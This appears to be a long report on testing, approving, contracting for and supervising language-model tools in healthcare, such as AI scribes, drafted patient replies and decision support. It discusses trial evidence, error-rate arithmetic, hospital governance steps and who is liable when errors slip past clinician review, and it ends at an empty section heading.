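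*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that tested the effect on health directly. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or harm such as a missed diagnosis. Two physicians who didn't know the patient's group judged each case.

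Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the team adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because patients were spread unevenly. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. The trial doesn't show a benefit and makes a large one unlikely.

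The records improved again, with experts' reviews of 2,000 visits showing about 70% higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis, notes and treatment plan when clinicians had the tool. Antibiotic prescribing for fever didn't change. Experts also reviewed 1,000 red-alert outputs and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of the 1,000 cases, and the experts thought 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. None of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, was linked to the tool.

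There are several reasons why fewer errors might not have led to healthier patients. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, and detecting a modest change in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. It also didn't include the coaching and rankings used in the earlier study. Before Penda introduced those, the tool's effect on treatment errors was only 4% and not statistically significant. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool.

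Other trials provide little evidence about patients' health, often because they measure something else. A trial in San Diego, *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, randomised 66 emergency physicians, and its main outcome was compliance with a sepsis checklist. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of help with referrals, not of diagnosis or treatment. PEACH, an assistant for care around surgery, didn't significantly reduce documentation time in a trial across 272 encounters. *Calibrated Reliance* criticises the PEACH analysis for moving 26 cases in which nobody used the tool into the comparison group, which weakens randomisation's protection against bias.

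Decision support can save lives in the right setting. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which software read electrocardiograms and warned doctors about those at high risk of dying. Deaths within 90 days fell from 4.3% to 3.6%. The software, which was not a language model, gave one specific warning about patients already in danger, whereas AI Consult commented on complaints ranging from coughs to rashes in people who would mostly recover anyway.

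### How many clean notes are enough

Suppose the example hospital reviews 300 notes from its scribe, use (a), and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* notes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. With 300 notes, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%.

At 100,000 notes a year, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 notes with serious errors. The actual number could be far lower, or zero, but the hospital can't tell from the review. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 notes and find no serious errors, which would take 250 hours at five minutes a note. If they found one, they would need to check about 4,700 notes in total to reach the same conclusion.

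The calculation makes four assumptions:

- **The notes are a random sample of those the scribe will write.** A sample from one quiet clinic says little about the emergency department.
- **The cases are independent.** Notes from the same doctor tend to resemble each other. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for such clustering by planning for a sample 1.5 times as large. By that measure, 300 notes are worth 200, and the limit rises to 1.5%.
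- **The reviewers miss nothing.** If they catch only half of the serious errors, the limit doubles to 2%.
- **Nothing changes afterwards**, including the model, its prompts and the mix of patients.

Penda's early audit found no unsafe outputs in 99 cases, which is still consistent with a true rate of about 3%. Experts later found that 4.2% of red-alert outputs were unsafe, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it came from a newer version and only from visits that had triggered an alarm. By the same arithmetic, a company would need about 300,000 clean summaries to support the rate of less than one in 100,000 that Pieces Technologies advertised.

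### What the reporting guidelines cover

Researchers have written checklists of what a study of medical AI should report, but the older ones don't suit language models well. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* explains that one of them, TRIPOD+AI, assumes a fixed dataset with defined inputs and outputs.

| Guideline | Studies it covers | Examples of what it asks for |
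|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Developing, adapting or evaluating a language model for healthcare | Model version, prompts, data sources, how people or models graded the output |
| CHART (2025) | How well chatbots give health advice or summarise clinical evidence | The exact questions, the date of testing, how the team judged the answers |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small, early tests of decision support in live care | How clinicians used the tool, errors, changes made during the study |
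| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials of AI | Version, how staff handled inputs and outputs, analysis of errors |

Reporting guidelines such as CONSORT-AI help a hospital judge a vendor's evidence. If a paper doesn't name the model version, the hospital can't know whether the results apply to what it is buying. But the guidelines cover how studies are reported and don't determine whether a tool may be deployed. A study that follows every item may still report that the tool failed, and the guidelines don't stop a hospital from installing a tool that nobody has studied. Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI in their study of AI Consult, which Kenya's device regulator had decided was outside its scope.

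### Who sets the pass mark

Outside device law, nobody sets a required test or a pass mark. The FDA's proposed benchmarking elements would apply only to devices, England's DCB0160 standard doesn't set an acceptable error rate, and providers of high-risk systems will choose their own thresholds under the EU's AI Act. One hospital could therefore introduce an AI scribe after checking 50 of its notes and another after checking 5,000, without either breaking a rule on testing.

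A hospital has to set its own standard, and should do so before anyone looks at the results. For use (a), it could define a serious error as one that might change treatment, such as an invented allergy, and choose the highest rate it would accept. It should then run the same review on notes that doctors wrote without the scribe, since those contain errors too. For use (c), suggesting diagnoses, the hospital should also count correct diagnoses that doctors abandoned because of the tool, which a review of the model's output alone would miss.

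## Approving and introducing a model in a hospital

A US hospital that is satisfied with a model's test results must still decide who may use the model, on what terms and for how long. Most guidance on these decisions is voluntary. The best-known guidance comes from the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies.

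Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from September 2025, covers seven elements, including governance, data security, bias and staff training. CHAI (2026) followed it in May with eight playbooks that give more practical steps. In June, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for healthcare organizations, not individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced the first certificate for a health network in July. A certificate is evidence that a hospital has a process for approving AI, but not that its AI scribe writes accurate notes. The law firm Baker Donelson suggests in *AI Governance in Health Care* that the certificate may help a hospital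 in litigation or with regulators.

The American Medical Association's 2025 governance toolkit, also voluntary, covers many of the same topics but puts executive accountability first, whereas CHAI advises organisations to begin by listing the AI tools they already use. CHAI's order seems better for a hospital that already uses AI scribes, because an executive can't be accountable for tools that nobody has listed.

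The full procedure has nine steps:

| Step | Choice to make | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Which tools count, including AI features in software the hospital already owns | Staff use a tool that isn't on the list |
| 2. Named owner | Who answers for this tool | Doctors report errors and nobody acts |
| 3. Risk tier | How much harm an error could do, and who would catch it | The tool gains a new function but keeps its old tier |
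| 4. Contract | Which terms the hospital won't sign without | Doctors notice a change in the model before the hospital hears of it |
| 5. Local validation | Which errors to count, and how many are acceptable | The only error rates on file come from the supplier |
| 6. Staff training | What users must know before they get access | Users can't name the tool's common mistakes |
| 7. Telling patients | Notice or consent, and who asks | Patients learn of a recording from their notes |
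| 8. Limited start | How many users, for how long, compared with whom | The hospital expands the pilot before looking at the results |
| 9. Criteria for stopping | Which results would end the project, and who decides | Results are poor but nobody has the authority to switch the tool off |

HIPAA, Section 1557 and the state rules on recording and disclosure cover parts of steps 4, 5 and 7. The rest is largely voluntary for a US hospital whose tool isn't a medical device.

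### From inventory to risk tier

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) has more detail on the early steps. The council is a coalition of healthcare organisations that advises the US government on threats to the sector. The guide covers AI inside record systems, chatbots and transcription tools, but leaves AI that individual staff use for personal productivity to a separate policy. It might therefore not cover a doctor who pastes a consultation into a consumer chatbot to tidy up a note, so a hospital should ask about such use when it compiles its inventory.

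The council splits responsibility for each tool. The IT team installs it, while a "business owner" is responsible for validating it and monitoring its performance for changes. For a scribe, the owner should probably be a senior clinician who depends on the notes. The Joint Commission and CHAI also want someone with technical expertise to lead AI use across the hospital, and they want its board to receive regular reports.

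A tool's risk tier determines how much checking it gets. The council has four tiers, from low to critical, and puts a tool in the medium tier if people review all its outputs and keep full control. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for community clinics, instead rates a tool on several factors separately. It would rate a scribe low risk on human oversight if a relevant expert always reviewed the draft, but high risk on data transparency if the vendor disclosed nothing about the model's training data.

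The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest that a hospital can check documentation tools "periodically" and should check tools that inform clinical decisions more often. These categories overlap, because the next doctor will treat the note as fact when making a decision. Checking documentation tools less often also assumes that doctors read the drafts, so a hospital that does this should check whether they do.

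### When a scribe starts to make suggestions

The council lists ambient listening products as "non-FDA regulated" but doesn't explain why. Vendors generally sell these scribes only as a way to record visits, which probably keeps the products outside the definition of a device. The vendor normally reaches this conclusion without a decision from the FDA, so the hospital should ask for the vendor's reasoning in writing.

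If a doctor says "let's get a chest X-ray" and the scribe prepares the order for signature, the software has recorded the doctor's decision. If it proposes an X-ray that nobody mentioned, it has made a recommendation. That function is decision support, and it stays outside device law only if it meets the four criteria. A scribe that chose and placed orders by itself would be much harder to keep outside device law.

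The hospital should then treat the scribe as a new tool and return to step 3, because the earlier tests measured whether notes matched conversations, not whether the suggestions were good. A vendor can add suggestions in a routine update, so the contract should require new clinical functions to be off by default.

### Contract terms with an outside supplier

**Version pinning** lets a hospital stay on the version it tested until it agrees to an update. The council's sample contract comes close to this by letting the customer delay or reject an update that fails its tests and requiring the vendor to help restore the previous version. However, a scribe company often rents its foundation model from another company, which may retire the old version. The council suggests at least 12 months' warning before a vendor discontinues a product. A hospital should ask for a similar commitment about the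 foundation model, although the vendor may not be able to give one.

**Notice of changes** should come 30 days before a planned update, with release notes and a chance to test it first, according to the council's sample. Its guide suggests 72 hours for security patches. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial of Abridge's scribe at the University of Wisconsin in which the researchers had no control over sudden updates and no notice of them. They couldn't be sure that the scribe worked the same way in week 15 as in week 2. The *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* from the law firm Epstein Becker Green goes further and recommends that customers have the right to approve significant algorithm changes. The contract should define "significant", because a short edit to a scribe's prompt can change every note.

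**Data use** terms limit what the supplier can do with recordings and notes. The council's sample bans training or improving any model on the hospital's data without written consent that names the data and the purpose. It counts feedback and annotations as the hospital's data, so the supplier would also need consent to train a model on doctors' corrections. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) advises the parties to settle who owns the resulting models and insights as well as the original data. Joint Commission and CHAI add a ban on re-identifying patients from de-identified data.

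**Audit logs** should let the hospital reconstruct how a mistake happened. The council's sample requires comprehensive logging and lets the customer audit the vendor on 30 days' notice. For a scribe, the hospital needs the model version, the original draft and the signed note, as well as a security log of who opened the record, because otherwise it can't tell whether the scribe or the doctor introduced an error.

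**Indemnity** is a promise to cover the other party's losses from outside claims, such as a patient's lawsuit. Under the council's sample, the vendor covers claims arising from the model's output, "subject to Customer's proper use". A vendor could argue that a doctor who signed a wrong note hadn't used the scribe properly, which would remove the protection when the hospital needs it.

The sample also caps the vendor's total liability. It exempts privacy violations and gross negligence from the cap, but not ordinary harm to patients, even though the council's commentary warns against inappropriate caps for such harm. Epstein Becker Green advises matching the cap to the clinical risk. The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures, but that policy doesn't clearly cover an AI scribe whose notes a doctor signs.

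### Checking notes for omissions and inventions

Unedited notes from AI scribes can be much worse than notes written by clinicians. Researchers from the Veterans Health Administration had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five standardised primary care visits (UW Medicine, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases, by as much as 23 points on a 50-point scale (epocrates, *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care*, 2026).

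The gap is large enough that a hospital shouldn't let AI drafts into the record unread. It doesn't show that doctors write worse notes with an AI scribe than without one, because nobody had corrected the drafts, and clinicians writing for a study may take more care than they do at the end of a long clinic.

Notes from real care in Wisconsin look better. Across 7,966 notes, Afshar and Baumann report average scores of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, which includes invented content, and 4.57 for thoroughness, which covers major omissions. The lowest content score was 3.97, for bringing information together. A language model seems to have done the scoring, and the slides include no scores for human notes on the same scale, so we can't tell from these figures whether the scribe improved the notes. Professional coders found that notes written with the scribe matched the final billing diagnoses better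 than notes written without it (6.87 against 5.94 out of 10). This helps a hospital's finance department, but it doesn't necessarily mean the patient histories are more accurate.

Omissions are harder to find than inventions. A doctor who reads "allergic to penicillin" may remember that the patient said no such thing, but nothing in the draft points to a symptom that the scribe left out. Reviewers who weren't at the visit need the recording, so for its local validation of use (a), the example hospital could keep recordings for a short period, with patients' consent, and have reviewers compare each one with the draft. The validation should include visits with interpreters, strong accents or several people talking. The Wisconsin trial is little help with such visits, because 98.1% of its visits were with patients who preferred English.

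The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend making sure that developers or hospitals have tuned or tested tools on local data, but they set no sample size or acceptable error rate. CHAI's slides include validating local performance only "when applicable". A hospital could therefore follow much of the guidance and do very little testing of its own.

### Training staff and telling patients

CHAI calls training for the specific use a "must have" and general AI literacy "nice to have", which seems the right priority. A doctor about to use an AI scribe gains more from seeing ten drafts with known errors, including omissions, than from a lecture on how neural networks learn. Wisconsin required participants to complete the training before joining its trial, and a hospital can require it before giving staff access.

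Joint Commission and CHAI are vaguer about telling patients. They recommend notice "when appropriate" if AI directly affects care, and consent "where and when relevant". Given the lawsuits over scribes, a hospital that records conversations should not rely on such loose wording. It can reasonably ask every patient for consent. Afshar and Baumann report that 99.92% of patients consented and 22 declined, which implies that clinicians asked at roughly 27,500 visits. Refusals may be more common elsewhere, since most of the Wisconsin patients were white and English-speaking, but clinicians can type the note themselves if a patient declines.

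### What scribes save in practice

Two randomised trials at US academic centres show what a hospital can expect when it starts on a limited scale. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another scribe called Nabla or their usual way of working. The trial ran for two months from November 2024.

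Physicians with the Nabla scribe spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, with a plausible range from 1.8% to 17.2%. Those with the DAX scribe spent 1.7% less, which was not statistically significant. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits, so the averages may understate the time saved in those visits.

Scores for stress and working conditions improved with both scribes. Work exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, although the Nabla result was not quite statistically significant. Surprisingly, DAX did at least as well as Nabla on exhaustion even though it didn't clearly save time. Perhaps it lets doctors listen instead of typing, a benefit that measuring time doesn't capture. Or perhaps the physicians answered more positively because they knew they had been assigned a scribe. Physicians reported clinically significant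 inaccuracies "occasionally" with both products, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event.

The Wisconsin trial gave the scribe to 66 clinicians in three waves, in random order. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a 20% fall in burnout, 21 minutes less spent on notes and 30 minutes less work outside working hours. The figure for notes is fairly reliable, but the after-hours figure isn't, because it shrank to about 11 minutes and lost statistical significance when Afshar and Baumann excluded the top 3% of observations. Consultant360 reports that professional fulfilment, the trial's other main outcome, did not rise significantly.

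The clinicians in Wisconsin had all said they were willing to use a scribe, and they too knew when they had access to it. But the share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, and enthusiasm for a new tool is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Studies without random assignment mostly find similar savings. In a comparison of 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with 6,772 who didn't, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation in an eight-hour day (The Medical Republic, *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*). Their after-hours work did not change significantly (ReachMD, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions*, 2026). In emergency departments, AI scribes saved 1.6 minutes a note and human scribes saved 3.3, but neither helped physicians see more patients per hour (Mass General Research Institute, *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency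 Physician Documentation Burden*).

Results for burnout vary more. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians in six health systems, found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. This was a quality improvement study, not a randomised trial, so part of the fall may have other causes. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no significant change in burnout in a single medical group. Most doctors there reported saving hours a week outside clinic, but the record system logged only 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. A hospital should measure time from the system's logs and use surveys for what only doctors can report, such as exhaustion.

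A scribe therefore probably saves 15 to 20 minutes a day for a clinician who uses it regularly, and makes the day less tiring for many. That may be worth paying for, but it isn't enough to justify booking several more patients into each clinic, which would use up the saved time and could leave doctors less time to check the drafts.

### A limited start, and a way to stop

Wisconsin's staggered design is a good model for step 8. The team gave the scribe to 22 clinicians first, another 21 six weeks later and the remaining 23 six weeks after that. Those still waiting served as the comparison group. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) sets out the team's procedures for other hospitals. CHAI's sequence is similar, with a silent evaluation, a small pilot and then wider use, although silently evaluating a scribe still requires recording patients.

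CHAI also tells organisations to set clear criteria for withdrawing a tool, but its slides don't suggest any. The example hospital might stop using its scribe if serious errors are more common in the scribe's notes than in doctors' own, if most doctors have stopped using it after three months, or if the supplier changes the model without notice. A single invented drug allergy that led to harm might justify pausing the scribe while the owner investigates.

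The hospital needs to agree these criteria before the pilot, because it soon becomes difficult to stop. Afshar and Baumann's team interviewed ten clinicians after the trial, and nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital removed the scribe. The health system has since expanded its use to 556 clinicians. The number using remote human scribes has fallen from 250 to 35, which has saved $4.4 million. Most of those clinicians would have no human scribe to return to if the software got worse.

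### Hospitals that test and hospitals that can't

Many US hospitals report some local testing, but the surveys mostly cover older predictive models rather than language models. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals in *Health Affairs* (2025). Of the 65% that used predictive models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins, and those belonging to larger health systems, were more likely to conduct these evaluations. The federal health IT office later reported higher figures for 2024, with 82% of hospitals using predictive models evaluating them for accuracy and 74% for bias, although the two analyses may count evaluation differently.

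Neither survey shows how thorough the testing was. CHAI says fewer than 30% of health systems have formal AI governance, but gives no source for the figure.

Money affects nearly every step. The Wisconsin team had informaticians, statisticians, professional coders and access to the record system's usage logs. CHAI describes community clinics as having limited IT, stretched compliance staff, high turnover and little power to negotiate with vendors. It also says their patients face a higher risk of biased outputs, so these clinics have the most reason to test a model but are often the least able to do it.

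CHAI offers free templates, including sample contract terms from Mercy and Kaiser Permanente, two large health systems, and suggests that clinics share services with their peers. The council has a shorter set of baseline questions for small and rural organisations. Templates help a clinic know what to ask for, but a vendor can still refuse. Joint purchasing would probably help more, because a network of 30 clinics has more to offer a vendor than each clinic would alone, and needs to validate the scribe's basic performance only once.

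A clinic with ten doctors can run a modest version of the Wisconsin trial. It could draw lots to choose five doctors to use the scribe first, compare the time both groups spend on notes, and have a colleague check a few drafts each week against recordings. This would reveal only large problems, such as a scribe that regularly leaves medications out of notes, but the clinic would find them before the other five doctors started using it.

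## Clinician review of outputs and liability for errors

Many rules on medical language models rely on a clinician to catch the model's mistakes. In the US, decision-support software stays outside device law only if a professional can review the basis for its recommendations. California waives its AI notice for messages that a clinician has reviewed, and the MHRA's guidance leaves an AI scribe in Britain unregulated only if a clinician checks its notes. None of these rules specifies how many errors the reviewer has to catch. Recent studies suggest that doctors miss many, yet the doctor who signs is usually held responsible for the result.

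### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's advice alongside ordinary references. Half the physicians got the advice unaltered, while the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

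Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (plausible range 8 to 20). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages include three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the planted errors caused the whole gap, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases they affected.

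Training didn't fully protect these physicians from flawed AI advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because all of them had it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so we don't know whether flawed advice was worse than none. A current model would probably make serious errors less often than in the trial's three cases out of six, but doctors may check a more reliable model less carefully, as participants in the AI Airlock's workshops warned.

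Showing doctors a model's sources may help them review its answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a dermatology assistant that cites its sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answers and citations, judged whether the citations supported the answers, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

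Physicians were more likely to follow the assistant's advice when citations seemed to support it, whether the advice was right or wrong. When physicians were initially right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may have been harder to spot. Still, the result raises a concern about the US decision-support exclusion, since a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation and be misled by it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

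Doctors also ignore good advice from AI. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study in which 101 US physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases based on real questions to specialists. They had no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for two. Their plans were better with AI, but they often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had included all its suggestions, the plans would have scored higher than both what they actually wrote and the model's own plans.

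Wu and colleagues also tested models without doctors. Following the models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a reviewer can easily miss, as with scribes' notes. The true share of omissions may be somewhat lower, because the automated grader often counted a step as missing when the model implied it without stating it.

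In both studies, doctors did better on average with AI than without it. The evidence is therefore no reason to avoid the tools, though it counts against treating a doctor's review as a guarantee that errors will be caught.

### Errors in drafted messages and notes

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation that closely resembles use (b), drafting replies to patients. They gave 20 primary care physicians a set of AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. Only one physician dealt with the errors in all four, and physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Physicians may be less careful in a simulation because no patient can be harmed, though knowing that they are being studied may also make them more careful.

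*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In one of them, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts for hypothetical cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death if nobody corrected them. Danielle Bitterman, who worked on that study, said that keeping a human in the loop is essential "but it isn't a single solution" (Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*).

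In live use, doctors have mostly discarded the drafts. Hu and colleagues list three pilots, using older models, in which clinicians initially used between 12% and 20% of them. In one, clinicians used only 2.6% with little or no editing. Correcting a bad draft also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a comparison of AI drafts with real replies, based on 146,000 conversations at a rural health system.

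Checking is incomplete for other documents too. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for documentation at least weekly, mostly through ChatGPT. These regular users said they checked 70% of outputs line by line, though the true share may be lower because people tend to overstate their own diligence. Those who trusted the tools more checked less. Nearly two-thirds of the regular users had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care.

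A hospital can't tell how carefully clinicians review a model's outputs by counting their edits. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that a clinician may change very little because the model is accurate or because they aren't reading closely.

### When review works

Review works best when the reviewer knows the facts and the error is visible. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. The audit also found six omissions, but physicians writing by hand left out the same items 58% of the time, so most were probably minor.

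*For the record*, a review of AI scribes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review also reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. At twenty notes a day, that would be an hour and a half of editing, which helps explain why scribes save so little time in practice.

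*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could see the model using tools than when they saw only its reasoning. Doctors are also commonly advised to form an opinion before they see the AI's, though the order may matter less than this advice suggests. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors using AI outperformed those with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

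A more radical option is for the expert to write and the model to check. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, two models working in sequence found a median of 16.5 formal errors per published guideline and flagged invalid scoring formulas that human reviewers had missed. They did this only when explicitly told to audit. When asked to update a guideline, models tended to copy its existing mistakes. Penda's AI Consult also checks what the clinician has written, but clinicians often didn't follow its alerts.

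For use (b), the example hospital could plant errors in practice drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, and measure how many its staff catch. It would learn more from this than from a signed training record, but it would have to ensure that no practice draft could reach a real patient.

### What professional bodies ask of clinicians

Professional bodies make individual clinicians responsible for checking AI output. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, issued guidance that makes physicians responsible for how they use AI. Under the guidance, physicians should apply their own judgement to AI output and be able to justify following a recommendation as well as rejecting one. The guidance doesn't bind state boards, but they can draw on it in disciplinary cases.

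The American Medical Association also wants physicians to review and validate AI outputs, according to OrthoSpineNews' *AMA says doctors should be at the forefront of AI*. The association calls the technology "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should support human judgement. It has lobbied to limit physicians' liability for using AI.

In Britain, the General Medical Council, which registers doctors, applies its ordinary standards to the use of AI instead of a separate AI code. Doctors remain responsible for decisions they make with AI, must work within their competence and must keep accurate records. A doctor who signs a note containing an allergy that an AI scribe invented has therefore signed an inaccurate record.

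These duties are reasonable when a doctor has one draft and time to read it, but much less so when the doctor has eighty to clear between appointments. The doctor can't inspect the model and often doesn't control the workload, and a professional code can't change either of these things.

### Who pays for a missed drug interaction

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, writes to the example hospital about a urinary infection. The model drafts a reply proposing the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which strengthens warfarin's effect, and doesn't mention the interaction. A doctor signs the reply and prescribes the drug, and the patient has a serious bleed. In the US, the patient could sue three parties:

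| Defendant | What the patient would argue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor (malpractice) | A reasonably careful doctor would have caught the interaction | Few for such a well-known interaction |
| Hospital (its own negligence) | It chose, configured or supervised the tool carelessly | Getting the hospital's internal records |
| Maker (product liability) | The software had a defective design or inadequate warnings | Showing that software is a "product" and that the defect caused the harm |

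The malpractice claim is the simplest. The drug interaction is in every standard reference, so an expert witness could easily say that the doctor should have known about it. The doctor can't use the software's suggestion as a defence. An obscure interaction would give the doctor a better defence, especially if the hospital had told staff that the software checked for interactions. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the US government, reports that small practices are uncomfortable with this position. Clinicians expect to be liable for any misdiagnosis, and unclear guidance on AI discourages them from using it.

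A hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs, even if it did nothing wrong itself. But many US doctors are independent contractors, and in those cases the hospital's own conduct matters more. For example, it may have connected the model to patients' messages but not to their medication lists, or ignored earlier reports of the same mistake. Its validation results and error reports would show what it knew, which could help the hospital if it acted on them and hurt it if it didn't.

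The patient could sue the maker, arguing that the software should have run an ordinary interaction check before proposing any drug. The maker would probably reply that it told doctors to check every draft and that the hospital decided which records to connect. Courts in many states let makers of prescription drugs and devices warn the doctor instead of the patient, and the software maker might ask for the same treatment. A 2008 Supreme Court decision blocks many state-law claims over devices with premarket approval, but it wouldn't protect a drafting tool that the FDA never reviewed.

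A court can divide responsibility for an error among the clinician, the hospital and the model's maker, and insurers usually pay. An indemnity in the supplier's contract can then move the cost between the hospital and the maker, but it doesn't affect whether the patient wins.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Patients in the EU will soon find it easier to claim against a product's maker. The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI used over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

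The patient doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective, that the patient suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Because a patient can rarely see inside a language model, the directive also changes the rules on evidence:

- **Disclosure.** If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
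- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the maker doesn't disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- **Presumed cause.** The court presumes that an established defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the patient shows that what the court presumes is likely.

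The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

In the warfarin case, the patient could ask for the maker's test results on drug interactions. Under the directive, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce the maker's liability, so the maker would owe the patient just as much even though the doctor missed the interaction. The maker could still try to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital. It also couldn't avoid liability on the grounds that a later update introduced the defect, if it controlled the update. The supplier of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of a foundation model.

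A hospital's negligence in using someone else's product still falls under national law, not the directive. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove. A hospital that substantially modifies a product may count as its manufacturer, so it should take legal advice before turning a general model into a diagnostic tool.

### What courts have decided

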